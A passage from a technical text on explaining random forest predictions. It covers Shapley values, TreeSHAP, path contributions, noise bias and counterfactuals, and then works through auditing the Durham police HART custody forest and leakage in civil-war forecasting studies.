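Importance scores and effect curves summarise many rows, but a borrower who disputes a decision, or an auditor who checks the complaint, needs an explanation of a single prediction. Loan F has an income of 50 and a debt of 14. The forest that averages Trees 1 and 2 gives it a default probability of 0, while the average prediction over the eight loans is 0.375. A feature attribution divides the difference of −0.375 between income and debt.

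### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for this division comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players to share what they earn together. If the players join one at a time, each one changes the total by some amount when they join. A player's share is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

To explain a prediction, the features are treated as the players, and the total for a group of features is the forest's prediction when only those features of F are known. The program fills in the unknown features with their values from each row of the table in turn, then averages the predictions. With one known feature, this average is that feature's partial dependence. The prediction is 0.375 when neither feature is known, 0 when only the income of 50 is known, 0.5625 when only the debt of 14 is known, and 0 when both are known.

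| Order | Change for income | Change for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Debt, then income | 0 − 0.5625 = −0.563 | 0.5625 − 0.375 = +0.188 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.469 | +0.094 |

F's high income lowers the predicted risk by 47 percentage points, and its high debt raises the risk by 9. For $M$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_j^R \cup \{j\}) - v(P_j^R)\big],$$

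where $R$ runs over all orders, $P_j^R$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in order $R$, and $v$ is the prediction when only the given features are known.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue for this formula with a result from game theory. Among methods that divide a prediction into a sum of credits, only this one has the following three properties. The credits add up to the prediction minus the average. A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero credit. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, its credit does not fall. Lundberg and colleagues call the credits SHAP values, short for Shapley additive explanations, and their algorithm for trees TreeSHAP.

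### Two ways to fill in what is unknown

TreeSHAP has two modes. The interventional mode fills in unknown features from a set of background rows, as in the calculation above. The path-dependent mode needs no background rows. When a split uses an unknown feature, this mode follows both branches and weights them by the row counts stored in the tree, like the shortcut for partial dependence.

The two modes give different values for F when only the debt is known. In Tree 1, half the loans have an income up to 37.5, so the value is 0.5 in both modes. In Tree 2, F's debt leads to a node with four loans, three of which have incomes up to 42.5, so the path-dependent value is 0.75. The interventional value is 5/8, because five of all eight loans have incomes up to 42.5. The forest's average is therefore 0.625 in path-dependent mode and 0.5625 in interventional mode. The path-dependent Shapley values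 are −0.500 for income and +0.125 for debt. They add up to −0.375, the same as in interventional mode, so you can't tell from the sum which mode a program used.

Path-dependent values also depend on the order of a tree's splits, even when its predictions stay the same. A tree that splits first on whether debt is above 6.5 can make the same predictions as Tree 1, but three of the five loans on its high-debt side have low incomes, so its value with only the debt known is 0.6. The path-dependent credits for F change from −0.438 and +0.063 to −0.488 and +0.113, while the interventional credits stay the same. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two such trees whose top features under the path-dependent mode differ on a substantial part of the data.

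Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) that when features are correlated, path-dependent values can differ from interventional ones no matter how large the table is. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) showed with a counterexample that path-dependent values also need not match those obtained by filling in debt from borrowers with similar incomes. The row counts reflect the known features only where the tree split on them earlier.

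An analyst can switch modes without noticing because packages have different defaults. According to its documentation, the Python package SHAP currently defaults to the interventional mode if the user supplies background rows and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. The package shapiq defaults to path-dependent. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, although Liu and colleagues report that the interventional mode uses at most 100. The interventional mode is better for auditing a particular forest because it depends only on the forest's predictions and on background rows that the auditor can list.

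The units of SHAP values also depend on the model. For a scikit-learn classification forest, SHAP returns one set of values per class, in probabilities. For a two-class XGBoost model, it returns values in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, so the two models' SHAP values are not directly comparable.

### How TreeSHAP avoids the exponential sum

With 60 features there are about 10¹⁸ possible sets of known features, too many to try. TreeSHAP instead goes through each tree leaf by leaf, because a leaf's contribution depends only on the features on its path.

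In the path-dependent mode, a leaf's contribution to $v$ is its value multiplied by one factor for each feature on the path. For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the row passes every split on that feature along the path and 0 otherwise. For an unknown feature, the factor is the share of training rows that pass. The original algorithm avoids listing every set of known features by keeping a running total for each set size and updating the totals at every split down the tree.

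Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, give a more compact formula. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability $p$. The Shapley value is the expected change from learning feature $j$, averaged over all $p$ from 0 to 1. For one leaf this gives

$$\phi_j = R\,(q_j - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{k \neq j}\big[1 + (q_k - 1)p\big]\,dp.$$

$R$ is the leaf's value times the share of training rows that reach it. The product covers the other features on the path. For each feature, $q$ is 0 if the row fails one of the path's splits on it, and otherwise 1 divided by the share of training rows that pass.

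Tree 2 has only one leaf that predicts a default, and three of the eight loans reach it, so $R$ is 0.375. F passes the debt split, as do half the rows, so $q$ is 2 for debt, but F fails the income split, so $q$ is 0 for income. The credit for income is −0.375 times the integral of $1+p$, or −0.563. The credit for debt is 0.375 times the integral of $1-p$, or +0.188. Averaging these with Tree 1's −0.438 and +0.063 gives −0.500 for income and +0.125 for debt, as found above.

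The interventional mode has a similar shortcut, which *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains. The program compares the row being explained with one background row at a time. On a path to a leaf, some features pass their splits only with the explained row's values and others only with the background row's values. A mixture of the two rows reaches the leaf only if it takes each of these features from the row whose value passes, so each path acts like an AND condition, whose Shapley values have a simple formula.

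The original path-dependent algorithm takes time proportional to $TLD^2$ per row, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. This is about 2 billion steps for 500 fully grown trees with 6,320 leaves and a depth of 25, compared with about 1.2 million for 500 boosted trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6. Forests are therefore much slower to explain than typical boosted models. *Elucidating the Grey Atmosphere* (2025), which explains a forest that predicts the density of the upper atmosphere, switched to a faster package, Fast TreeSHAP, for this reason.

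Newer algorithms reduce the effect of depth, but several of them suit deep forests poorly. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the running time to the order of $TLD$, though Wettenstein and colleagues describe it as numerically unstable. The second version of Fast TreeSHAP is as fast, but only after a preparation step that grows exponentially with depth. Quadrature-TreeSHAP evaluates the integral above at eight fixed values of $p$. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different features, and in experiments eight values were also enough for deeper trees. On 12 XGBoost models, it was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU. Wettenstein and colleagues have added it to XGBoost. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that its own program was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP on a GPU in 17 of 18 tests. When both programs used the same number of values of $p$, it was slower in two tests, both with forests.

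The interventional mode normally takes time proportional to the number of background rows, because it repeats the comparison for each one. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes methods that process the background rows once and reuse the result. With 1,000 rows to explain and 1,000 background rows, they replace a million comparisons with about 2,000 passes. However, their preparation time grows quickly with tree depth, so limiting the background to a few hundred rows may be more practical for a fully grown forest.

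### The older method of path contributions

A much simpler attribution method follows a row's path through each tree and credits each change in the average outcome to the feature used at that split. Li and colleagues' corrected impurity score uses the same contributions. Ando Saabas popularised the method in a Python package, and *Forest Floor Visualizations of Random Forests* (2016) traces it to earlier work by Kuz'min and Palczewska.

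Tree 1's first split sends F to a leaf with no defaults, so income gets a credit of −0.375 and debt gets 0. In Tree 2, the debt split raises the average from 0.375 to 0.75, and the income split lowers it to 0. Averaged over both trees, the credits are −0.563 for income and +0.188 for debt. The next table adds loan H, which has an income of 70 and a debt of 8.

| Method | F, income | F, debt | H, income | H, debt |
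|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | −0.469 | +0.094 | −0.313 | −0.063 |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | −0.500 | +0.125 | −0.313 | −0.063 |
| Path contributions | −0.563 | +0.188 | −0.188 | −0.188 |

For each loan, every method divides the same −0.375 among the features. For H, path contributions give income and debt equal credit, while both modes of TreeSHAP give income five times as much credit as debt. Rerunning the forest supports TreeSHAP here, because setting H's income to 20 raises its predicted default probability to 0.5, while no increase in debt changes the prediction.

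Path contributions are calculated in a single order, the order in which the tree splits on the features. Lundberg and colleagues show that this gives splits near the root too little credit when the outcome requires several conditions at once. Suppose the prediction is 1 only if two independent features are both "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. For a row with two "yes" values, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 at the first split and to 1 at the second, so the second feature gets twice the credit of the first, although their roles are identical. The Shapley value is 0.375 for each feature.

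A forest with many trees splits on features in many orders, so the bias partly averages out. Loecher and Qi (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, found that path contributions and Shapley values gave nearly the same scores and rankings for forests, and that path contributions took much less computation. Path contributions are a reasonable first look at a large forest. The example of H is a reason to use Shapley values for a small forest or a disputed individual case.

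### From single predictions to a ranking

Values for many rows can be combined into a picture of the whole forest. The interventional values for all eight loans are as follows.

| Loan | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | +0.313 | +0.313 |
| B | +0.094 | −0.469 |
| E | −0.063 | −0.313 |
| F | −0.469 | +0.094 |
| G | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| H | −0.313 | −0.063 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.258 | 0.258 |

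A summary plot (or beeswarm plot) has one horizontal strip per feature. Each row of the data appears in the strip as a dot, placed at its Shapley value and coloured by the feature's value. In the income strip, the high incomes would lie on the left, where the credits are negative. A bar chart shows only the averages in the last line, which many analysts use to rank the features globally. Here income and debt tie, as they did in the earlier scores.

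The bar chart doesn't show how widely an effect is spread. A feature that adds 0.5 to the predicted risk of 1% of patients has the same average as one that adds 0.005 to everyone's. Lundberg and colleagues explained a boosted model of mortality for 14,407 people and found that the summary plots for many medical tests had long tails, meaning that rare measurements had large effects on the predicted risk of particular people.

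A dependence plot shows a feature's value on one axis and its Shapley value on the other. F and H both earn more than 42.5, where partial dependence is 0, yet their income credits are −0.469 and −0.313. Liu and colleagues explain such differences with a formula that, for two features, adds half of the interaction to the feature's own effect. For F, income alone has an effect of −0.375, debt alone +0.188, and their interaction −0.188. Adding half the interaction to each effect gives the credits of −0.469 and +0.094 above. Because a single credit combines a feature's own effect with its interactions, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately. TreeSHAP can calculate the interaction values.

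The program can also divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. In a model of how long hospital procedures last, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error did not look unusual, but the share credited to one of the rooms changed as soon as the swap began.

A low average SHAP value does not prove that the forest ignores a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a model that clearly uses a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero for every row in the data. The rows lie on a ring, and the model's predictions at impossible combinations of feature values off the ring cancel the feature's effect. They recommend shuffling each column separately and calculating SHAP values for the shuffled rows. They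 proved that if a feature's value is zero for every row this shuffling could produce, the model doesn't depend on the feature on those rows.

### Credit for noise

Useless features can also receive nonzero Shapley values. In 2020, Loecher linked this to the training rows. In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023), Loecher repeated the five-feature experiment of Strobl and colleagues. The average absolute Shapley values were biased towards useless features with many categories, though less strongly than impurity importance was. Li and colleagues found that this bias grows with tree depth.

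A useless feature can receive credit for a prediction because the credits must add up to that prediction. Fully grown trees memorise the outcomes of their training rows, including the random part of those outcomes. Some feature must receive credit for the random part, and features with many possible splits get much of it. The trees trained on a given row all push the prediction towards that row's outcome, so their credits accumulate. In trees not trained on the row, the credits for a useless feature vary more randomly in sign and partly cancel.

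Loecher therefore calculates two values for each row and feature, an in-bag value from the trees trained on the row and an out-of-bag value from the trees that left it out. For each feature, Loecher then fits a line that predicts the out-of-bag values from the in-bag values, and multiplies the in-bag values by the line's slope $\beta_j$. In a simulation with 240 rows, the in-bag values explained 91% of the variance in the out-of-bag values for the useful feature and at most 5% for the other features, whose values therefore shrank towards zero.

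To measure the improvement, Loecher generated datasets of 2,000 rows with 50 features, five of them useful. The next table gives the probability that a useful feature ranks above a useless one, averaged over 100 datasets.

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| Shapley values, all trees | 0.66 |
| Shapley values, out-of-bag trees only | 0.73 |
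| Shapley values multiplied by the slope | 0.89 |

The effect on single explanations can be large too. Loecher trained a forest on the Titanic passengers with their ID number as an extra feature. For passenger 42, the ID received the second-most credit, while passenger class ranked only fourth. After the correction, the ID received almost no credit.

After the credits are multiplied by slopes, they no longer add up to the prediction, so Loecher rescales all of a row's credits by a common factor to restore the sum. This can go wrong when credits have opposite signs. If a useful feature has a credit of +0.10 with a slope of 0.9, and a useless one has −0.20 with a slope of 0.05, the shrunken credits are +0.09 and −0.01. The original credits add up to −0.10 and the new ones to +0.08, so the factor is −1.25 and the useful feature's credit becomes negative. The correction is therefore safer for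 rankings than for explaining single predictions.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) avoids the second calculation by giving each feature a range of credit and using the pessimistic end, so features with unstable importance receive less credit. A simpler precaution is to explain only rows that no tree was trained on, as *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) does for boosted models.

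Whether it is an error to credit a noise feature depends on the question. Loecher points out that a forest does use passenger IDs if it splits on them, so an auditor should report the uncorrected value as a fault in the forest. A researcher who wants to know what influenced survival should use the corrected value.

### Which rows should supply the missing values?

When features depend on each other, the interventional mode extrapolates, as shuffling does. Conditional Shapley values avoid this by filling in unknown features only from rows that resemble the case in its known features, but they can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the row to explain. Given only $x_2$, the expected prediction is 0.9. Averaging over both orders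 of adding the features gives conditional values of 0.55 for $x_1$ and 0.45 for the unused $x_2$, compared with interventional values of 1 and 0.

Conditional values are also hard to calculate. F is the only loan with a debt of exactly 14, so the literal conditional prediction is F's own prediction, 0, and income and debt get −0.188 each. A usable method needs a statistical model of which rows count as similar, and that model's errors affect the explanation.

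Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that interventional and conditional Shapley values each have a use. They trained a logistic regression on loans from a lending site, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. Using the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. In their second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response. The conditional ranking identified more of these genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model relied on just one.

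The distinction between marginal and conditional importance also applies to single predictions. An auditor can use conditional credit as a warning that a model may depend indirectly on a feature it excludes. Chen and colleagues found that body mass index received conditional credit in a mortality model that excluded it, because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. A lender's model could depend on a protected attribute in the same way, although they note that checking the correlations directly would also reveal this.

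### When the credit goes to the wrong feature

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to even exact Shapley values. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. For F, an income of 50 guarantees a prediction of 0 at any debt, but a debt of 14 alone does not guarantee it. Debt is therefore irrelevant by this definition, yet its Shapley value is +0.094.

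The credits can even rank the features in the wrong order. For example, a model might predict a loss of 4 for any borrower with a guarantor. For borrowers without one, it predicts 5 if their debt is high and 1 if it is low. If the four kinds of borrower are equally common, the average prediction is 3.5. For a borrower with a guarantor and high debt, the guarantor alone determines the prediction, but the debt gets more credit.

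| Order | Change for guarantor | Change for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, then debt | 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| Debt, then guarantor | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 | 4.5 − 3.5 = +1 |
| Average | 0 | +0.5 |

The debt gets all the credit and the guarantor none. The two features are independent, so filling in missing values differently would not help. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for yes/no models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to any number of features, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs models in which an irrelevant feature gets the most credit.

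One reply is that the Shapley value is meant to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, not to identify which features guarantee the result. In the example, that difference is only 0.5 because the guarantor's two effects cancel. But people commonly read a large Shapley value as the reason for the prediction, and for this borrower that reading is false. These proofs show that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary forests.

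We can keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. For example, if a set of features counts as 1 when its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, F's income gets all the credit and its debt gets none. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) proposes a corrected score with a different value function, assuming features are independent and uniformly distributed. Real tables rarely satisfy that assumption, and checking guarantees over all possible rows again includes combinations that do not occur.

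### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. Practitioners had no established, principled way to resolve the conflicts, so they may rely on a misleading explanation when choosing a model.

Explanations sometimes disagree because they measure different things, as interventional and conditional values do, and the auditor has to choose which one to use. They can also disagree because of approximation, for example when there are too few background rows, which more computation fixes. An auditor can test the remaining disagreements by changing the disputed features within a plausible range and rerunning the forest's prediction, as with loan H above. Choosing the method whose answer looks most sensible is risky, because a sensible-looking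 explanation may hide a fault in the forest.

### What would change the decision

A rejected applicant may care more about what to do next than about credits. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would produce the desired outcome, such as "with an income 10,000 higher, you would get the loan". Suppose the lender refuses any applicant with a default probability of 0.5 or more. Loan D has an income of 35, a debt of 9 and a default probability of 1, and three changes would bring that probability down to 0.

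| Change | Total change, thousands | Total change, as a share of each column's range |
|---|---|---|
| Income to just above 42.5 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Debt down to 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| Income to just above 37.5 and debt down to 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.09 |

The smallest change in money is to reduce the debt, but relative to each column's spread, the smallest is to change both income and debt slightly. The table contains no loan with an income between 37.5 and 42.5 and a debt between 6.5 and 8.5, so the forest is extrapolating when it approves a loan in that range. Shapley values give D's income and debt equal credit, but they don't show how much either would need to change.

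Finding the best counterfactual is harder for a forest than for a tree. The forest's thresholds form a grid of cells, and the best counterfactual lies in the nearest cell with the desired outcome. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the forest, according to *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023). The problem is NP-hard. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes shortcuts that start from the counterfactual of a single tree. These can fail because a change that alters one tree's vote may also alter the votes of others.

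*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) turns the search for a counterfactual into an optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly, within seconds even for large forests. The user can forbid impossible changes, such as a lower age, and require the counterfactual to resemble real rows. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) compares several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets, and its tests include forests that average probabilities. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) indexes the cells in advance so that later queries are fast.

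A counterfactual shows exactly how the forest's prediction would change with different inputs, but it doesn't establish how the borrower's actual risk would change. If D reduces the debt to 6.5, this forest will approve the loan, but a retrained one may not, and D may be just as likely to default as before.

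## Carrying out and reporting an audit

An auditor should check the data and the forest's accuracy before explaining anything, because if the forest learned from leaked data, its importance scores and effect plots mostly reflect the leak. The table gives a workable order for the checks.

| Step | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | No result could count as a failure | Name the decision, the people it affects and a limit for each kind of error |
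| Get the forest, its data and its code | The forest does not reproduce its recorded predictions | Stop until the supplier has found the difference |
| Recheck accuracy on untouched rows | Accuracy is well below the reported figure, or close to that of a trivial rule | Report the new figure and look for the cause |
| Look for leakage | Accuracy drops when related rows stay together or test rows come later | Correct the split, remove the leaking columns and retrain |
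| Rank features by impurity and by shuffling | The rankings disagree, or a random column beats a real feature | Trust shuffling on unseen rows over impurity |
| Group dependent features | Each feature scores low alone, but the group scores high | Report the group's score beside those of its members |
| Plot effects | Partial dependence and ALE curves differ | Plot two features together or split the rows into groups |
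| Refit without protected features and their proxies | Accuracy hardly changes | Question why the model needs them |
| Compare errors between groups | The gap exceeds its sampling error | Find out which error differs and whom it harms |
| Repeat over seeds and resamples | Decisions or top-ranked features change | Grow more trees and report the range |
| Report | A second person cannot recompute a figure | Supply the missing file or setting |

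### A forest for police custody

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the University of Cambridge. Sheena Urwin, who worked for the force, evaluated it in her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016). When officers brought a suspect into custody, the random forest predicted whether and how seriously the suspect would offend over the next two years. "High risk" meant a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, "moderate risk" meant only less serious offences, and "low risk" meant none.

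HART learned from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012 and used 34 features. Most describe the suspect's earlier offences. The others include age, gender, the first part of the home postcode and a commercial code for the type of neighbourhood. The features do not include ethnicity, according to UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending based on data*. The forest has 509 trees and over 4.2 million decision points, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* by Oswald, Grace, Urwin and colleagues (2018). That is about 8,250 per tree. Oswald and colleagues observe that the force could publish all the decision points, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort.

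An audit of HART needs a narrower question than "Is it fair?". Oswald and colleagues explain that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offers an alternative to prosecution. A forecast that was too high or too low could therefore deny someone a place. An audit could test, for example, whether the share of suspects with a high-risk forecast is the same in every postcode area among those who commit no serious offence in the next two years.

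The auditor needs the saved forest, the training table with dates and an identifier for each person, the code that prepared the data, and the settings. The auditor can check whether these match by running a few recorded cases through the forest. In HART's data, for example, the number of years since a suspect's last serious offence is set to 100 if there was none, so an auditor who left that cell blank would be testing different inputs from the ones the police used.

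### Accuracy on new arrests

Urwin ran the forest on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which were in its training data, and compared its forecasts with the offences recorded over the following two years.

| | Out-of-bag, 2008–2012 | New events, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders with a high-risk forecast | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| High-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |
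| Low-risk forecasts followed by a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |

A rule that always forecast moderate risk would have been right for 48.4% of the 2013 events. The forest did better, but two-thirds of its high-risk forecasts were wrong. That was partly deliberate, because the force had weighted errors in training so that missing a serious offender counted most.

Urwin concludes from the last row that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding this error, but the figure applies only to suspects with a low-risk forecast. Of the 1,765 events followed by a serious offence, the forest rated 931 as high risk, 726 as moderate and 108 as low, so it put 47% of them in too low a category. An audit report should give both percentages, because the first measures how reliable a low-risk forecast is and the second measures how often the forest underrates the risk when a serious offence follows.

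An audit should also compare the forest with whatever it would replace or support. In 888 cases in 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts without seeing HART's, and their forecasts matched HART's 56.2% of the time. Officers chose "moderate" in 63.5% of cases and the forest in 56.6%, so they would have agreed about 45% of the time by chance. Agreement does not show which forecast was right. A later study found the forest only slightly better, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*.

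### Leakage between arrests

Urwin attributes the fall in accuracy to the usual drop on new data and to changes in crime, since recorded violence and sexual offences were rising. But the share of events followed by a serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%, while the share of serious offenders that the forest correctly identified fell by 20 percentage points. Leakage is another possible cause.

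HART's table has one row per custody event, so many people appear in it repeatedly. The suspects HART rated as high risk in 2013 had on average 22 earlier custody events. Two arrests of the same person a month apart share 23 of the 24 months in which new offences count, so they usually have the same outcome. A tree that leaves out one of these arrests has often trained on the other. It can also link the two, because six of the features record the person's age at a first offence of some kind, which rarely changes between arrests. The out-of-bag accuracy was therefore probably too high.

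The 2013 test has a milder version of the problem. The outcomes of arrests in 2012 depend on offences up to the end of 2014, so the training table contains information about what some people did during the test period. A stricter test would train on arrests up to the end of 2010, whose outcomes were complete by the end of 2012, and test on 2013. An auditor would also remove anyone in the training table from the test set to measure accuracy for people new to the police.

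An importance ranking would probably not have revealed this fault. Shuffling age at first offence stops the forest from recognising individuals and also breaks any real pattern, so the feature would score highly. Criminologists expect early offenders to reoffend more, so the high score would not look suspicious. Comparing scores on out-of-bag rows with scores on people absent from the training table would be more informative.

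### The civil-war forecasts

Leakage can also create an apparent advantage over simpler models. *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset* (Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, 2016) reported that a random forest predicted the start of civil wars significantly better than three versions of logistic regression. The paper described the forest's predictions as out-of-sample, but the code had made them on rows used in training. A separate re-analysis, *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, found that Muchlinski and colleagues had also used the same cross-validation to choose the settings and to estimate the error, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

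In *Seeing the forest through the trees*, Muchlinski and colleagues defended their main conclusion, arguing that a study can be sound even if it does not replicate exactly, and that forests were still much better than logistic regression at predicting rare events such as civil wars. The first point is true in general, but later evidence went against the second for civil wars. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) re-examined the papers on civil war prediction that claimed a large advantage for complex models. Every such claim failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

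The project's website lists three kinds of leakage in this field:

- Researchers prepared the training and test rows together.
- They used illegitimate features, which would not be available for a real prediction or which stand in for the outcome.
- They let information from later periods into the training data.

Data preparation can leak the outcome into the inputs, as the loan table shows. Suppose a program fills in each missing debt with the average debt of borrowers who had the same outcome. Without loan B, that average is 12 for borrowers who defaulted and 7.75 for those who repaid. If the program does this for test rows too, a split at 8.5 classifies every borrower with a missing debt correctly, because the filled-in value was calculated from the outcome.

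Importance scores can help find only some of these faults. An illegitimate feature often ranks far above the rest, though someone who knows the subject has to judge whether that information would be available when the prediction is made. Filled-in values may raise a column's score, but a high score for a useful column does not look suspicious. Testing on training rows does not show in the ranking, so the out-of-bag error is a better check for it, since it would be much higher than the error on the supposed test rows.

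Kapoor and Narayanan found that reading the papers could not have revealed any of the civil-war errors. An earlier report on the case, *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, describes finding the errors by reading the code. With one exception, its researchers did not rerun papers whose text and code looked sound, so they could have missed other faults. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) also surveyed earlier reviews and counted at least 294 papers in 17 disciplines affected by leakage. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", which requires them to justify the absence of each type of leakage.

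### Rankings and plots for HART

Urwin shows partial dependence plots for two of the 34 features, age at arrest and age at first offence, and no importance ranking. A careless ranking of HART's features would be misleading. The postcode and neighbourhood columns each have more than 20 categories, which inflates their impurity importance compared with a two-valued feature such as gender. Shuffling would instead understate their importance, because the two columns carry much of the same information.

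Shuffling would also create impossible records. If a program shuffles the years since the last serious offence but not the number of serious offences, some suspects with no serious offences will be listed as having committed one two years ago. The auditor should shuffle the columns about each type of offence together, and the two location columns together. Even then, a suspect with no violent offences could receive a record of serious ones, so the auditor should also check the largest groups by refitting the model.

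Coding suspects who have no earlier offence of that type as 100 years also affects the plots. No suspect has a value between the longest real interval and 100, so any curve drawn there is extrapolation. Plotting suspects with and without an earlier offence of that type separately avoids the gap.

### Protected features and the postcode dispute

The dispute over HART was mainly about where suspects lived. Durham had paid the data company Experian for neighbourhood profiles, some with stereotypical descriptions such as "heavy TV viewers", according to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. The BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude' profiling* reports Experian's reply that its information came largely from surveys and public data and that it tried to avoid stereotyping. Researchers involved with HART acknowledged that postcode could be indirectly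 related to deprivation. By 2017 the force was removing some of the postcode information, according to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*.

HART's developers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a given postcode "has no direct impact on the result", because the forest combines it with all the other predictors, according to ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements*. But one feature can still decide a forecast when it is combined with others. The two-tree loan forest combines income with debt, yet income alone decides the prediction for four borrowers.

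An auditor can test the claim by changing only the postcode and neighbourhood code in each row, within plausible combinations, and counting how many forecasts change. Urwin found a strong statistical association between postcode and forecast (a chi-squared statistic of 1,611 with 54 degrees of freedom), but this alone does not show that postcode itself affects the forecasts, because offending histories may also differ between areas.

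The auditor next refits the forest without either location column, since removing only one would let the forest use the other in its place. The auditor then compares the two forests on the same untouched rows, with several seeds for each.

- If accuracy stays the same and the gap in errors between areas shrinks, there is a good case for leaving the columns out.
- If neither changes, the remaining features probably carry the same information. A small forest that tries to predict the area from those features can confirm this. In HART, the number of police intelligence reports on a suspect is a plausible candidate.
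- If accuracy falls, the auditor should report by how much and for which outcomes. The force can then decide whether the benefit justifies the use of location.

The same tests apply to gender, which HART used openly, and to protected features that a model leaves out. To run them on an omitted feature, the auditor needs a record of that feature even though the forest doesn't use it.

### Comparing errors between groups

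Urwin compares the forecasts for men and women but not the errors. Based on the published shares, about 21% of men's custody events and 7% of women's received a high-risk forecast. The gap could reflect a real difference in offending or a fault in the forest, and the forecasts alone cannot show which.

Groups can also differ in one kind of error without differing in another. Let $p$ be the share of a group that commits a serious offence, $c$ the share of those offenders whom the forest rates as high risk, and $r$ the share of high-risk forecasts that prove right. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly rates as high risk is then

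$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot c.$$

Suppose that in two areas the forest flags 60% of serious offenders as high-risk, and half its high-risk forecasts are right. If 10% of suspects in the first area and 20% in the second commit a serious offence, the false positive rates are 6.7% and 15%. A high-risk forecast is equally likely to be right in both areas, but a suspect who won't commit a serious offence is more than twice as likely to get one in the second. No adjustment can make all three measures equal across the areas while $p$ differs, unless the forecasts are perfect. The auditor should report all three and say which one the audit question concerns.

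Small groups limit what a comparison can detect. About 97% of people arrested in Durham were white, which leaves roughly 450 events in 2013 for everyone else. If their rate of serious offending matched the overall rate, about 53 of these would have led to a serious offence. The share of serious offenders the model correctly identified would then have a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and more if the same people appear repeatedly. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the model works equally well for both groups.

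The recorded outcome may be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had rated as low risk but who were recorded as serious offenders. Police took no further action in two of the cases, and a court acquitted the third suspect. HART was therefore predicting arrests, and more arrests happen where police patrol more. Offences outside the force's area were not counted. If the outcomes are biased, equal error rates do not make the forecasts fair. The only remedy is a better outcome measure, such as convictions, though these are also biased.

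### Repeating the work

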